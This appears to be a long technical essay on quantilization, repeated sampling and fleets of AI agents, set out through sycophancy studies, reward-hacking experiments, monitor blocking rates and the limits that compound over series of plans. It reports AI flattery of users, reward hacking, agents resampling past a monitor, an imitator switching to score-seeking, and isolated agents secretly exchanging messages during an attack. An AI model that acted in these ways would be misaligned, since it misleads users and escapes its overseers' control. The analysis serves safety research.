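The preference with the best evidence is for answers that agree with the user. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants on conflicts between people. In one, participants read about a dispute in which crowd opinion put the user in the wrong, followed by an AI answer that either took the user's side or did not. In the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model for eight rounds. In both experiments, participants rated the agreeing answers 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. They also came away more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Drawing again until someone is satisfied is harmful when, as here, people rate an answer higher because of its fault.

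This fault is also common. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on posts by people whom a Reddit community had judged in the wrong, and on average the models told these people they were not in the wrong in 51% of cases. If repeated answers to one question vary as much as answers to different questions do, a user who regenerates an answer to avoid criticism will seldom need more than a few tries.

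Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, came closer to testing selection. They had 500 people talk briefly with three unlabelled assistants, one agreeable, one neutral and one challenging, and then choose which to continue with. Participants chose the agreeable one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected from random picking. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often cited objective advice. In another of their studies, participants rated an agreeable assistant above a neutral one for giving confidence and clarity about next steps, but no higher for practical advice.

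An increase from a third to 54.6% multiplies the odds by about 2.4. If a judge's acceptances followed the same ratio, a fault present in 10% of drafts would appear in about 21% of accepted outputs. This estimate is rough because participants chose a conversation partner rather than a finished text, but it suggests a much weaker effect than the ratio of 50 in the worked example.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model four sets of instructions and had about 400 people use it to discuss policy questions or improve emails. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the version without special instructions 59.6%, and the most flattering version 8.7%. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But they did not rate the flattering versions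 above the ordinary one, which already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark. People may punish disagreement more than they reward flattery. Each participant used only one version, with about 50 people per version in each study, so the studies could have missed a moderate preference for flattery that appears when users compare answers side by side.

Some users want the output that a safeguard exists to prevent. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two large collections of real conversations and found that the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. On closer inspection, users tended to praise a model for not refusing an improper request. If such a user rejects every harmless output and keeps drawing, any output he accepts will be harmful, so the safeguard holds only if he gives up first.

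Programmers are a more favourable case, because they can often check what they are given. According to *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions*, Oertel and colleagues found that encouraging developers to look past the first candidate improved the quality of the code they adopted without harming productivity. But in *Grounded Copilot* (2022), an earlier study, some programmers examined the first suggestion closely and only skimmed the rest. If a flaw takes careful reading to find, a programmer who does this is more likely to accept a bad draw late in the series than early.

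### How often people draw again

There are few published figures on how many versions people discard before keeping one. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,155 conversations from 1,058 people using 20 models. Users retried the previous task in 2.9% of their messages and asked for a variation in another 2.3%. They started a new task in 37.7%, so there was about one retry or variation for every seven tasks. If nothing else counted as a draw, the average would be about 1.14 draws per task, and the limit on harm would be close to that of a single draw. But participants had ten minutes for each task, and the count covers only typed messages, so it would miss clicks on a regenerate button.

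The rate is much higher in creative work. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) reports production data from a creative assistant in which 44.4% of chat users reformulated a request, mostly to change something in an output they had already seen, such as its colour. *A Survey on Quality Metrics for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) describes a collection of 8.29 million prompts with their images, in which users often ran the same prompt several times with small changes. The survey interprets this as a sign that the first image had disappointed them.

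Many of these retries are not independent draws. When a user asks for a bluer version, the new output depends on the earlier one, so the formulas above do not cover it. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, distinguishes rejections, where the user undoes or refuses the agent's work, from corrections, where the user supplies missing information or redirects the approach. A retry after a plain rejection can be an independent draw, but after a correction the agent is working from a different request.

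### Why the draws go uncounted

Chat interfaces tend to hide the draws that do count. Cloudscape, a set of design guidelines for software interfaces, describes regeneration as a new sampling run with the same prompt and context, whose result replaces the original response. Each regeneration is thus an independent draw, as in the formulas, but only one answer remains visible. Usage statistics can also lose the number of draws. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) defines a retry rate as the share of responses that users regenerate at least once, so a response regenerated thirty times counts the same as one regenerated once. In the creative assistant above, when a user left the chat and exported a result, the system logged the export under a different session, so analysts who worked session by session counted such users as having given up. Linking a kept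 output to its earlier drafts requires an identifier that is recorded from the first request through to the final use.

Each try with a reworded prompt is also a draw. Suppose a user tries three fixed wordings once each and keeps one answer. The probability of ending up with any given answer is at most the sum of its probabilities under the three wordings. If two wordings produce a harmful answer once in 100,000 tries and the third does so once in 1,000, the limit is slightly above one in 1,000, and almost all of it comes from the third wording. The limit is calculated the same way when a user asks three models the same question.

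When people select in stages, the factors by which they can raise the risk multiply, as they did when software pre-selected plans for the manager. If five managers each regenerate until they like a plan, accepting one in ten, and a director picks one of their five, the limit is one harmful plan in 2,000, the same as for one manager who accepts one plan in 50. The director sees only five plans, and nobody sees all of the roughly fifty that were generated.

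Uncounted draws can lead to false findings when researchers use language models to label data, because a researcher who wants a positive result will keep a false one. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) describes researchers who modify prompts until the outputs support the conclusion they want, and repeats a warning that papers often leave out the number and history of the unsuccessful prompts. If each of 11 set-ups had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be 43%.

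In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social-science studies, using 18 models and several wordings of each prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect, at least one combination of model and wording produced a statistically significant effect. Even without deliberate selection, reasonable set-ups using the best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, though that figure also includes real effects that the labels missed. They judge selected analyses to be virtually undetectable afterwards, and recommend that researchers register their choices in advance and report every combination they tried.

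A fresh draw that nobody has selected can expose some of these results. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) used two tasks with no true effect. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020, which predate public language models, were written by AI. In the other, they judged which of two days' food logs had fewer calories, when neither day was lower on average. Across 20 models and 11 set-ups, the researchers looked for combinations that produced the false effect, then ran the same set-up on the next model released. The effect failed to recur in 17 of 23 cases on the reviews and in 32 of 44 on the food logs.

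Those rates are partly due to a low threshold for success. On the food task, a set-up counted as successful if at least 53 of 100 answers favoured the wanted day, and only two results reached the 59% needed for statistical significance on a conventional test. Smaller shifts often come from chance and disappear on the next try. However, more than a quarter of the selected results did recur, and drawing again cannot reveal a bias that the next model shares.

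## Acting on every draw in a long series

Suppose a planning assistant writes one plan every working day and the company carries out all of them, rather than regenerating each one until a manager likes it. The single-draw guarantee still holds for each plan, so none is more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. The implications for a whole year of plans depend on whether several plans can together cause harm that none would cause alone.

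### When harms add up

An *additive cost* is total harm that is the sum of the harms of the separate actions. If T draws come from the same quantilizer, and no action changes the situation for the next one, then

E_Q[total cost] = T·E_Q[cost] ≤ T·(1/q)·E_B[cost] = (1/q)·E_B[total cost].

The limit on expected harm relative to the base distribution does not depend on T. An assistant that draws from the top 10% causes at most ten times as much expected harm as careful planners would, whether it works for a day or for ten years.

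The absolute risk still grows with the number of plans. With a base rate of one harmful plan in a million and 250 plans a year, careful planners would produce a harmful plan in about one year out of 4,000, and the assistant in up to one year out of 400. After 100,000 plans, the assistant's expected number of harmful plans can reach one, which gives a 63% chance of at least one, compared with 10% for the careful planners. If the manager picks each day's plan from twenty drafts, the assistant's limit rises twentyfold, to one in 5,000 for a single plan and one in 20 for a year of plans.

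### When harm depends on the combination

A *joint harm* depends on a combination of actions and may be absent from each one alone. Suppose two suppliers can deliver an essential part to a factory. One plan drops the first supplier to save money, and a later plan drops the second. Either plan is harmless while the other supplier remains, but together they stop production. If careful planners drop each supplier one time in ten, and decide the two cases independently, they drop both one time in 100. If the plans that drop a supplier are exactly the top 10% by savings in each case, the assistant drops both suppliers every time. This makes each plan ten times as likely and the pair 100 times as likely.

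In general, the probability of a series is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the density ratios of the steps multiply.

P(a₁, …, a_T) / B(a₁, …, a_T) ≤ (1/q)^T

With q = 0.1, the ratio can reach one million in six steps. A combination that careful planners would produce once in a million series can then occur in every series. The ratio multiplies in the same way when the six plans come from six copies of the assistant on one morning.

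The ratio (1/q)^T is also typical of the repeated quantilizer. When the cut falls cleanly between options, every plan it writes has a ratio of exactly 1/q, so every series it writes has a ratio of exactly (1/q)^T. It always produces combinations that are extremely rare under the base distribution. This is harmless if the dangerous combinations are unrelated to the score, because they are then no more common among the assistant's series than among ordinary ones. In the supplier example they are closely related to it, because the saving that puts each plan in the top 10% also removes the factory's reserve.

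Many real harms fall between the additive case and the fully joint one. If the total harm is a sum of terms, each depending on at most k of the actions, and the draws are independent, the limit is (1/q)^k times the base harm, however long the series is. With k = 1 this is the additive limit. The supplier example has k = 2, so plans from the top 10% cause at most 100 times the base harm of that kind, whether the series lasts a year or a decade. If no harm needs more than three plans to line up, the limit is 1,000 times the base harm, which is a weak guarantee but does not get worse with time.

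Real planners do not decide the two supplier cases independently. Someone who knows that the company has just dropped one supplier will hardly ever drop the other, perhaps one time in 1,000, so careful planners drop both only once in 10,000 cases, and the assistant does so at most once in 100. This lower limit applies only if the assistant's base distribution takes earlier plans into account. If the assistant draws from the same fixed distribution every day, it is being compared with a planner who does not remember the previous day's decision.

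### Taylor's two examples

In a 2015 forum post, Taylor used a small game to show the difference between additive and joint costs. In each of two rounds, a player names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number. The base distribution is uniform, and q is 12.5%.

If the selector quantilizes each game separately, it picks a number between 0.875 and 1 each time, so the pair lies in a square of area 1/64 in the corner of the unit square. If the selector instead treats the pair as one option and ranks pairs by their total, it draws from the best eighth of all pairs, those with a total of at least 1.5. These pairs fill a triangle of area 1/8 that contains the square.

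Suppose that all the harm comes from pairs in the small square. Two draws from the base distribution land there one time in 64. The selector that quantilizes the pair lands there one time in eight, so its expected harm is 8 times that of the base distribution. The selector that quantilizes each game lands there every time, so its expected harm is 64 times that of the base distribution.

| Procedure | Average total score | Largest multiple of the base cost, joint harm | Largest multiple, additive harm |
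|---|---|---|---|
| Two draws from the base distribution | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| Best eighth of pairs | 1.67 | 8 | 4 |
| Best eighth in each game | 1.88 | 64 | 8 |

The last column is lower for pairs because a good pair can contain one mediocre number. The selector may name 0.6 in one game if it names 0.95 in the other, so it does not select strongly for high numbers in either game. The total score is lower for the same reason.

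Taylor's other example shows that the additive assumption can fail badly. Every minute, an AI system either buys or sells one share of Google stock, and the base distribution gives each choice a probability of one half. Another computer watches the trades, writes a 0 to a file for each purchase and a 1 for each sale, and runs the file as a program after a million trades. If the system sells only in the minutes that correspond to the 1s in the source code of a hostile AI, it creates that AI. Each trade had a probability of 50%, so someone who assumed additive costs would conclude that the system is at most twice as harmful as random trading. Yet the chance that random trading would write any particular million-bit file is about 1 in 10^301,030.

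Taylor adds that quantilizing each trade separately would not lead to this outcome. A score based on one minute's profit does not favour trades that spell out a program. But the limit on each step gives no protection by itself. With two equally likely options, the top half contains only one, so a 0.5-quantilizer takes the higher-scoring trade every minute and is a maximizer. If the score took distant consequences into account, the system could write any file while staying within a ratio of two at each step. Taylor's intuition was that quantilizing independent decisions is usually safe, and she asked for a condition on costs that would permit it while ruling out the trading case. One such condition is to limit the number of actions that can interact to k, which gives the factor (1/q)^k, but someone has to justify k from knowledge of the world.

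### Drawing the whole series at once

Taylor's pair of games suggests a remedy, which is to treat the entire series as a single option. The selector ranks complete series by total score and draws one at random from the top fraction q. The single-draw theorem then applies to the series, so any harm from the series as a whole stays within 1/q times its base level, including harms that require a million coordinated trades.

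A selector can still decide step by step within the same total if it selects less strictly at each step. For a total ratio of R over T equal steps, each step may keep the top R^(−1/T) of its options. With R = 10 and T = 100 this is 10^(−0.01), or 97.7%, so each step can discard only the worst 2.3%, which removes the occasional terrible plan but has little other effect.

The table gives the gain in total score over the base distribution for a simple case in which the score at each step is uniform between 0 and 1 and the steps do not affect one another.

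| Steps | Share each step may discard | Gain with that limit at each step | Gain from the top 10% of whole series | Gain from the top 10% at each step (joint ratio 10^T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68% | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 21% | 1.0 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 2.3% | 1.1 | 5.1 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 0.23% | 1.15 | 16 | 450 |

With a small limit at each step, the gain levels off near 1.15, because the share discarded at each step shrinks as the series gets longer. Ranking whole series gains more for the same guarantee. The totals of ordinary series vary by chance, with a spread that grows with the square root of the number of steps, and the best tenth average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. Still, at 100 steps, ranking whole series achieves only about a ninth of the gain from quantilizing each step separately.

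A designer can also divide the allowance unevenly among the steps, since only the product of the ratios counts. For a total ratio of 10, the system could draw from the top 10% at the most important step and follow the base distribution at the other 99. It could also draw from the top half at three steps and the top 80% at a fourth, and follow the base distribution at the rest.

Whole series can be ranked only if they are known in advance, but in most work the next step depends on how the world responds to the last one. The agent can instead draw a *policy*, a rule that fixes what to do in every situation. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, the source of the earlier agent that settles in one randomly chosen state, also covers agents that have to keep moving. Such an agent has a list of policies, each with its own set of high-reward states. It picks one policy at random,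 with probability proportional to the size of its set, and follows it from then on. Its long-run average true reward is at least δ·(1 − c), where δ is the observed reward that each policy averages and c is the corrupt share of all the states in the sets. If δ is 0.97 and c is 3%, the average is at least 0.94, however long the agent runs, because it makes only one random choice. The paper also notes that policies which tamper with the reward signal may be rare, since overriding a sensor can take a very deliberate sequence of actions. A random draw among complete policies benefits from that rarity, but a selector that chooses each action in turn can assemble such a sequence one likely step at a time.

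The limit applies only to the series that the designer counted. If the company quantilizes each year's plans as a whole at q = 0.1, and plans from different years can interact, the ratio after three years can reach 1,000.

### When the base policy is an imitation

The limit for a whole series helps only if dangerous series are rare under the base distribution. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this condition can fail when the base distribution is a learned imitation of a trusted person.

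For a model that produces its actions in sequence, the KL divergence over the agent's whole lifetime equals the expected sum of the divergences at each step. Each draw from the top 10% adds 2.30 nats, so 100 such draws add 230, whereas a single draw from the top 10% of whole series adds only 2.30 in total. A fixed lifetime allowance does not necessarily make a long series safe.

Their imitator is an ideal Bayesian predictor that has watched a trusted person act. It gives some weight to every computer program that could be producing the person's behaviour, and more to shorter programs. Each of these programs has a variant that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, then pursues a nearly maximal score. If the variant needs Δ extra bits of code, its initial weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original. Past data cannot lower this ratio, because the two programs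 have made the same predictions so far. When the new event occurs, the imitator therefore gives the score-seeking policy a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ), even if the trusted person would never act that way.

An agent whose lifetime allowance is about Δ bits can switch to the score-seeking policy and follow it for as long as it runs. It uses those bits only once, since each action that fits the policy raises the imitator's estimate that the next one will fit too. If Δ were 20, the imitator would give the policy a probability of about one in a million. A single draw from the top 10% of whole series could raise that to one in 100,000, but a selector that takes the top 10% at every step could reach certainty in about seven steps. More training data hardly helps, because Δ depends on how complicated the new event is to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the simplest event that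 has not yet happened grows more complicated extremely slowly.

This theorem is about an imitator that nobody can build, and Cohen and colleagues say that present systems are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. They fine-tuned a language model while penalizing it for moving away from the base model, Mixtral-8x7B. The base model tended not to assign very low probabilities to simple behaviours, and the fine-tuned model exploited that. They call the result bad but not catastrophic. They suggest instead using an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but this too requires approximation, and they had no way to test it.

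This argument also applies to quantilizers, whose guarantee is relative to the same kind of base distribution. An audit of a long-running selector should therefore measure how often the imitator itself goes wrong in unfamiliar situations, because a low rate of harm among the trusted planners it imitates does not show that the imitator is safe. If the planners never take some action and the imitator takes it once in a billion cases, the selector's density ratio relative to the imitator can be modest while its ratio relative to the planners is infinite.

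### Limiting where the system ends up

The additive limit for repeated draws holds only if no action changes the situation for the next, and in most series some action does. Suppose a company keeps a cash reserve, and each monthly plan either spends a third of the original amount or leaves the reserve alone. Careful planners spend one month in ten, so the chance that the reserve is gone after three months is one in 1,000. If spending scores well, an assistant that draws from the top 10% of their plans spends every month, and the reserve is certain to be gone. Say each month without a reserve costs one unit. The total cost is a sum over months, and no single choice became more than ten times as likely, yet the expected cost in the fourth month is 1,000 times what it is with careful planners.

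In 2018 Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, extended quantilization to such cases. She used the Markov decision process, a standard model with a finite set of states, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities that determine where each action leads from each state. Each state has a known reward and an unknown penalty of zero or more. The total penalty is the sum of the penalties of the states the system passes through, with later states discounted. Beyond this, the designer assumes only that a trusted reference policy's total penalty is at most η on average. A *quantilal* policy achieves the highest average reward minus penalty when an adversary chooses the worst penalties within that limit.

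For any policy π, let Z_π(s) be the share of discounted time that the system spends in state s, and let σ be the reference policy. Kosoy proves that the quantilal policy maximizes

(average reward under π) − η · max over s of Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s).

The proof is the one for a single draw, with shares of time in place of probabilities.

The maximum density ratio therefore applies here too, but to the states the system visits. In the reserve example, it would include the factor of 1,000 that the step-by-step ratio of ten leaves out. The formula also sets the strength of selection without a fixed q. Suppose η is 0.01 and the reference policy earns an average reward of 0.50, or 0.49 after the penalty. A policy that earns 0.80 with a maximum ratio of 10 is guaranteed 0.70, and one that earns 0.95 with a ratio of 60 is guaranteed only 0.35, so the quantilal choice among the three is the policy that earns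 0.80. If the reference policy never visits some state, the ratio there is infinite for any policy that does, so the quantilal policy avoids that state.

Kosoy shows that these policies share several properties with ordinary optimal ones. A quantilal policy can choose actions from the current state and the time alone. Under the usual geometric discounting, where each step counts a fixed fraction less than the one before, it needs only the current state. Its guaranteed value also approaches a limit as the discounting weakens and the horizon lengthens. That value is an average per step, so the total harm can still grow with the length of the series. Unlike an optimal policy, a quantilal one sometimes has to randomize.

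It is also practical to compute when the model is small. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, finds one by solving a linear program, a type of optimization problem for which efficient methods exist. The unknowns are the shares of time the system spends in each state taking each action. The constraints require that

- the shares are not negative and add up to one;
- the time spent in each state matches the time flowing into it from the starting point and from other states;
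- no time goes to states that the reference policy never visits;
- the guaranteed value is at most the average reward minus η times the ratio of every state.

The program maximizes the guaranteed value. The probability of taking an action in a given state is then the share of time spent on that state-action pair divided by the share spent in that state. If all inputs are fractions, the running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

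Kosoy's framework handles additive costs in a world where actions have lasting effects, but it can represent joint costs only if the state records the relevant history. If the state in the trading example is the current share price, no penalty on prices can represent the danger in the file. If the state includes the file, the framework works, because random trading almost never produces the dangerous file and any policy that writes it has an enormous ratio. But there are then 2^1,000,000 states, so an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states is useless. The designer therefore has to know in advance which parts of the history matter. The framework also assumes that the transition probabilities are known, and Kosoy left learning them to future work.

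*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) tested a related limit on trained agents. Fine-tuning of language models usually penalizes the KL divergence between the new policy's actions and those of a base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalized the difference between the two policies' *occupancy measures*, the shares of discounted time spent in each state taking each action. Their preferred penalty, the χ² divergence, depends on the average of the density ratio, while KL uses the average of its logarithm and Kosoy uses its maximum. Agents trained with an occupancy penalty achieved better true reward than those trained with an action penalty in traffic control, pandemic response, blood glucose regulation and the training of a language model from human feedback. In some of these environments, Laidlaw and colleagues had trouble finding any strength of the action penalty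 that prevented reward hacking and still allowed a real improvement on the base policy.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports less success in four grid worlds, simulated environments of a few squares each. The researchers trained a safe starting policy, a policy that exploited the faulty reward, and a policy that learned from the true reward. In many cases, no weight on an occupancy penalty ranked the true-reward policy above both of the others.

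Suppose the safe policy has an observed reward of 10, and an honest improvement has a reward of 14 and a divergence of 2 from the safe policy. A penalty weight of 2 or more on divergence cancels the honest gain. If the hack has an observed reward of 30 and a divergence of 6, ranking it below the honest policy takes a weight above 4, so no weight works. If the hack's divergence is 12, any weight between 1.6 and 2 works. Penalties on visited states therefore help when cheating takes the system much further from familiar states than honest improvement does, and the two sets of experiments probably differ in how far that was true. A cap on the maximum ratio has the same problem, because it limits the harm but may also rule out the improvement.

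### Bits of influence and accumulated gains

The growth of the ratio over a series can be read in two opposed ways. LessWrong's index page *Quantilization* lists a pseudonymous 2021 post arguing that a quantilizer amounts to an optimizer with limited output. On this view, an optimizer that may send n bits scores as well as a quantilizer with q = 2^(−n), give or take a constant number of bits.

A quantilizer and an optimizer limited to short strategies can roughly match each other. There are at most 2^(n+1) strategies that take n bits or fewer to write down, so the best one makes up at least one part in 2^(n+1) of them. If the base distribution favours short descriptions, a quantilizer with q slightly smaller than 2^(−n) does at least as well as that strategy. Conversely, the optimizer can use a fixed pseudo-random list of strategies drawn from the base distribution. About one in 2^n of them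 belongs to the top 2^(−n), so the first such strategy almost certainly appears within a small multiple of 2^n entries. The optimizer can identify it by its position in the list, which takes about n bits, plus a constant number for the instruction to use the list.

By this count, the planning assistant's 3.3 bits of selection amount to 3.3 bits of output. The post concludes that quantilizers are a failure, because MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and found that unsatisfactory. This seems too harsh for one draw, because an optimizer with 3.3 bits can do little more than point to one of ten plans that somebody else prepared. The unknown constant may also be larger than 3.3, which would make the equivalence almost meaningless. The equivalence means more over a series, because each draw adds its own bits while the constant for the list is counted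 only once. A hundred plans carry about 332 bits, or 42 characters of plain text, and ten years of daily plans carry about 1,000 characters. In the trading example, one bit a minute adds up to a program of 125 kilobytes.

The bit count measures how much information a series of choices could encode if something were using them for that purpose, not how much harm to expect. A hundred unrelated plans whose harms add up carry the same 332 bits and still cause at most ten times the base harm.

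Kosoy treats the same accumulation as the point of the method. In her chess example, an AI helps a player by repeatedly looking for a short sequence of moves that leads to a position he judges good but could have reached on his own only with luck. Each step stays close to what he might have done, but over a whole game the steps add up to far better play than his own. If each step covers five moves, drawn from the top 10%, a forty-move game has eight steps, and the ratio for the whole game can reach 100 million. On his own, he might play such a game once in 100 million attempts. Kosoy accepts that the result would be weaker than a chess program that simply tried to win, but thinks it might still be good enough.

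A critic in the same discussion pointed out that chess programs beat people partly by making moves that people think are bad. When a system is much better than its user at judging moves, the user may also misunderstand why many of the moves they both rate highly are good. The critic then raised the problem of long-range goals, such as turning off the stars. If the goal is an end state and not a single action, an AI can rate each small action by whether it leads there, and the guarantee for repeated steps is much weaker than for one draw over the whole series. Kosoy replied that this misreads the proposal, in which each step aims only at the user's own evaluation at the end of that short interval, not at advancing a long plan. The critic accepted the correction but noted that the scheme then depends heavily on those evaluations.

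Kosoy's reply deals with deliberate steering, for the same reason that a trader scored over one minute does not write programs. It does not deal with harms that build up because every step favours the same thing. In the supplier and reserve examples, nothing plans ahead, and the damage comes from a steady preference for savings. The user's protection there depends on whether the evaluation at the end of each interval includes what earlier steps have used up. A chess position shows every piece the player has lost, but a monthly plan that reports only this month's savings does not show the reserve. A manager who approves the plan on that basis can reach a state that careful planners would almost never have reached.

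## Running many copies at once

A manager who carries out one plan a day can stop when a plan goes wrong. If 100,000 offices each run a copy of the planning assistant and carry out its plan on the same morning, every plan is in effect before anyone sees a result. Each copy draws once from the top 10%, so each plan has at most a one in 100,000 chance of being harmful. That limit applies to each office's plan, not to the total number of harmful plans across the company.

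### From one copy to a fleet

Let h be the limit for one copy, and let X be the number of harmful plans among N copies.

E[X] ≤ N·h

Pr(X ≥ 1) ≤ N·h

The first line adds up the probabilities copy by copy. The second is the *union bound*, under which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Neither line requires the copies to be independent. With 100,000 copies, N·h equals one, so the company should expect at most one harmful plan on average. The union bound then gives no information, because every probability is at most one. The same happens for any selector once N reaches 1/h.

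If the draws are independent, the chance of at least one harmful plan is at most 1 − (1 − h)^N, a slightly tighter bound.

| Copies | Expected harmful plans, at most | Chance of at least one, at most, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

The 63% figure is the same as for 100,000 plans in a row, but when plans run in a row, the company can react between them. A company that carries out a million plans one after another and stops at the first harmful one suffers at most one harm, while a million copies acting at once can cause ten on average.

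If the copies don't choose independently, harm can be certain at 100,000 copies. Suppose the company wants no two offices to have the same plan. The software cuts the top 10% of the base distribution into 100,000 equal slices, shuffles them, and gives each office a plan from a different slice. Each office's plan still follows the quantilizer's distribution, but together the offices cover the whole top 10%. If the harmful plans fill exactly one slice, some office always receives a harmful plan.

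### How large fleets are

Fleets of roughly this size already exist. In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had about 30,000 AI agents running at once on its main internal platform, doing research and engineering, according to company figures reported in CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

Each agent acts many times, so there are far more draws than agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, a report on the same figures, adds that Anthropic's monitoring system analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month, or roughly 33,000 for each of the 30,000 places. If each decision had up to a one in 100,000 chance of being harmful, the limit on the expected number of harmful decisions would be about 10,000 a month. Lowering that limit to one would require a limit of one in a billion per decision, and a selector that draws from the top 10%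 would then need a base rate of one in ten billion. Most agent decisions are much smaller than a business plan, so their base rate of harm is presumably much lower, but reaching one in ten billion would take a very large reduction.

The monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out. It blocked about one decision in 47,000, which came to more than 21,000 in the month, or nearly 700 a day. Some blocked actions may have been harmless, and the monitor may have let harmful ones through. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reach a person.

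A monitor is also a judge, so an agent that tries again after a block is resampling. If the monitor accepts 46,999 of every 47,000 actions, the harms it misses become only about 1.00002 times as common among the actions carried out. This calculation assumes independent draws, so it does not cover an agent that changes its approach in response to the block.

Future fleets may be far larger. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, a summary of Epoch AI research, estimate that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents running today's most capable models. Delays in building data centres could postpone this. If 100 million copies of the planning assistant each wrote one plan a day, the limit would allow 1,000 harmful plans a day, while the same number of careful planners would write 100.

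### Copies that fail together

Copies often fail for the same reason. The software may send every office the same stored plan, or every copy may read the same faulty price list. Copies of one model also share their weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so they all have the same flaws.

Suppose the designer thinks there is a 1% chance that training left a flaw that makes one plan in 1,000 harmful, and that otherwise no plan is harmful. Averaged over both possibilities, the chance that a single plan is harmful is one in 100,000, as before. Running 100,000 copies would produce about 100 harmful plans at once if the flaw exists and none otherwise. The expected number is still one, but the chance of at least one drops from 63% to 1%.

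The same holds whatever the designer's uncertainty looks like. Let H be the unknown rate of harm that all copies share, and let the draws be independent once H is fixed. Then

Pr(X ≥ 1) = 1 − E[(1 − H)^N] ≤ 1 − (1 − E[H])^N.

The inequality holds because (1 − x)^N curves upwards, so its average over several values of H is at least its value at the average H. A shared flaw therefore never makes the chance of at least one harmful plan higher than it would be if the copies were independent. But the expected number of harmful plans is the same in both cases, so if a shared flaw lowers the chance of harm, it also raises the average number of harmful plans when harm does occur.

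The next table compares 1,000 independent copies with 1,000 copies that always produce the same plan. Each copy is harmful one time in 100,000.

| Harmful plans on one morning | Independent copies | Identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| At least 2 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| At least 3 | 1 in 6 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| All 1,000 | 1 in 10^5,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

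Independent copies are worse when a single failure does all the damage, as when any copy could publish a dangerous secret. Identical copies are 1,000 times safer in that case, but they are worse when the company can absorb only a few failures. If a bad plan leaves one depot without stock for a week, neighbouring depots can cover for it, but nobody can cover for 1,000 empty depots. In this example, independent copies become safer when it takes at least three simultaneous failures to cause the harm. When the total harm is just the sum of the harm from each failure, the expected total is the same either way.

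Correlation also removes the protection that comes from multiplying small probabilities. Suppose a factory stops only if two particular offices both drop their supplier, and the copy in each office decides to do so at most one time in 1,000. If the copies decide independently, the factory stops at most one time in a million, but if they always agree, it can stop as often as one time in 1,000.

An operator can partly trade one of these risks for the other. If the company replaces half of the 1,000 identical copies with a separately developed model that has the same risk, and the two models fail independently, the chance that some office fails doubles to one in 50,000, but the chance that every office fails drops to one in ten billion.

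### When copies exchange messages

All the figures for independent copies assume that the copies are in fact independent, and operators may be wrong about that. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated an incident in which agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that in July 2026 roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Multiplying those agents' separate probabilities of failure would have given the wrong figure for the risk of their failing together.

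Messages between copies can also push the expected number of harmful plans above N·h, which correlation alone cannot do. The limit holds even if the copies aren't independent, as long as each copy, taken alone, has a harm rate of at most h. But a copy that has read another copy's message chooses its plan in a new situation, where harmful plans may be much more common even among careful planners. Suppose one copy circulates a plan that saves money by skipping safety checks, and careful people who had read that message would write a harmful plan one time in 1,000. A copy that reads it and draws from the top 10% can write a harmful plan up to one time in 100. If 100,000 copies have all read the message, the limit on the expected number of harmful plans rises from one to 1,000.

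An operator who has tested copies only in isolation has measured the harm rate h only for isolated copies. To apply the limit to copies running together, the operator needs either a harm rate measured among communicating copies or good evidence that the copies have no way to communicate.

### Selection across a fleet

Suppose 100 branches of a company each use a copy of the model to draw one plan, and head office keeps the one with the largest projected savings. This is best-of-100 selection, so by the n/q limit the kept plan can be harmful up to one time in 1,000. With 30,000 copies, the limit rises to 30%, even though each copy draws only once.

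The damage grows again if head office then orders every branch to follow the winning plan. One time in 1,000, all 100 branches carry out a harmful plan, so the expected number of harmed branches is 0.1, compared with 0.001 if each branch had followed its own plan. In general, the expected number is at most N·h when branches follow separate plans and at most N²·h when they all follow the winning one.

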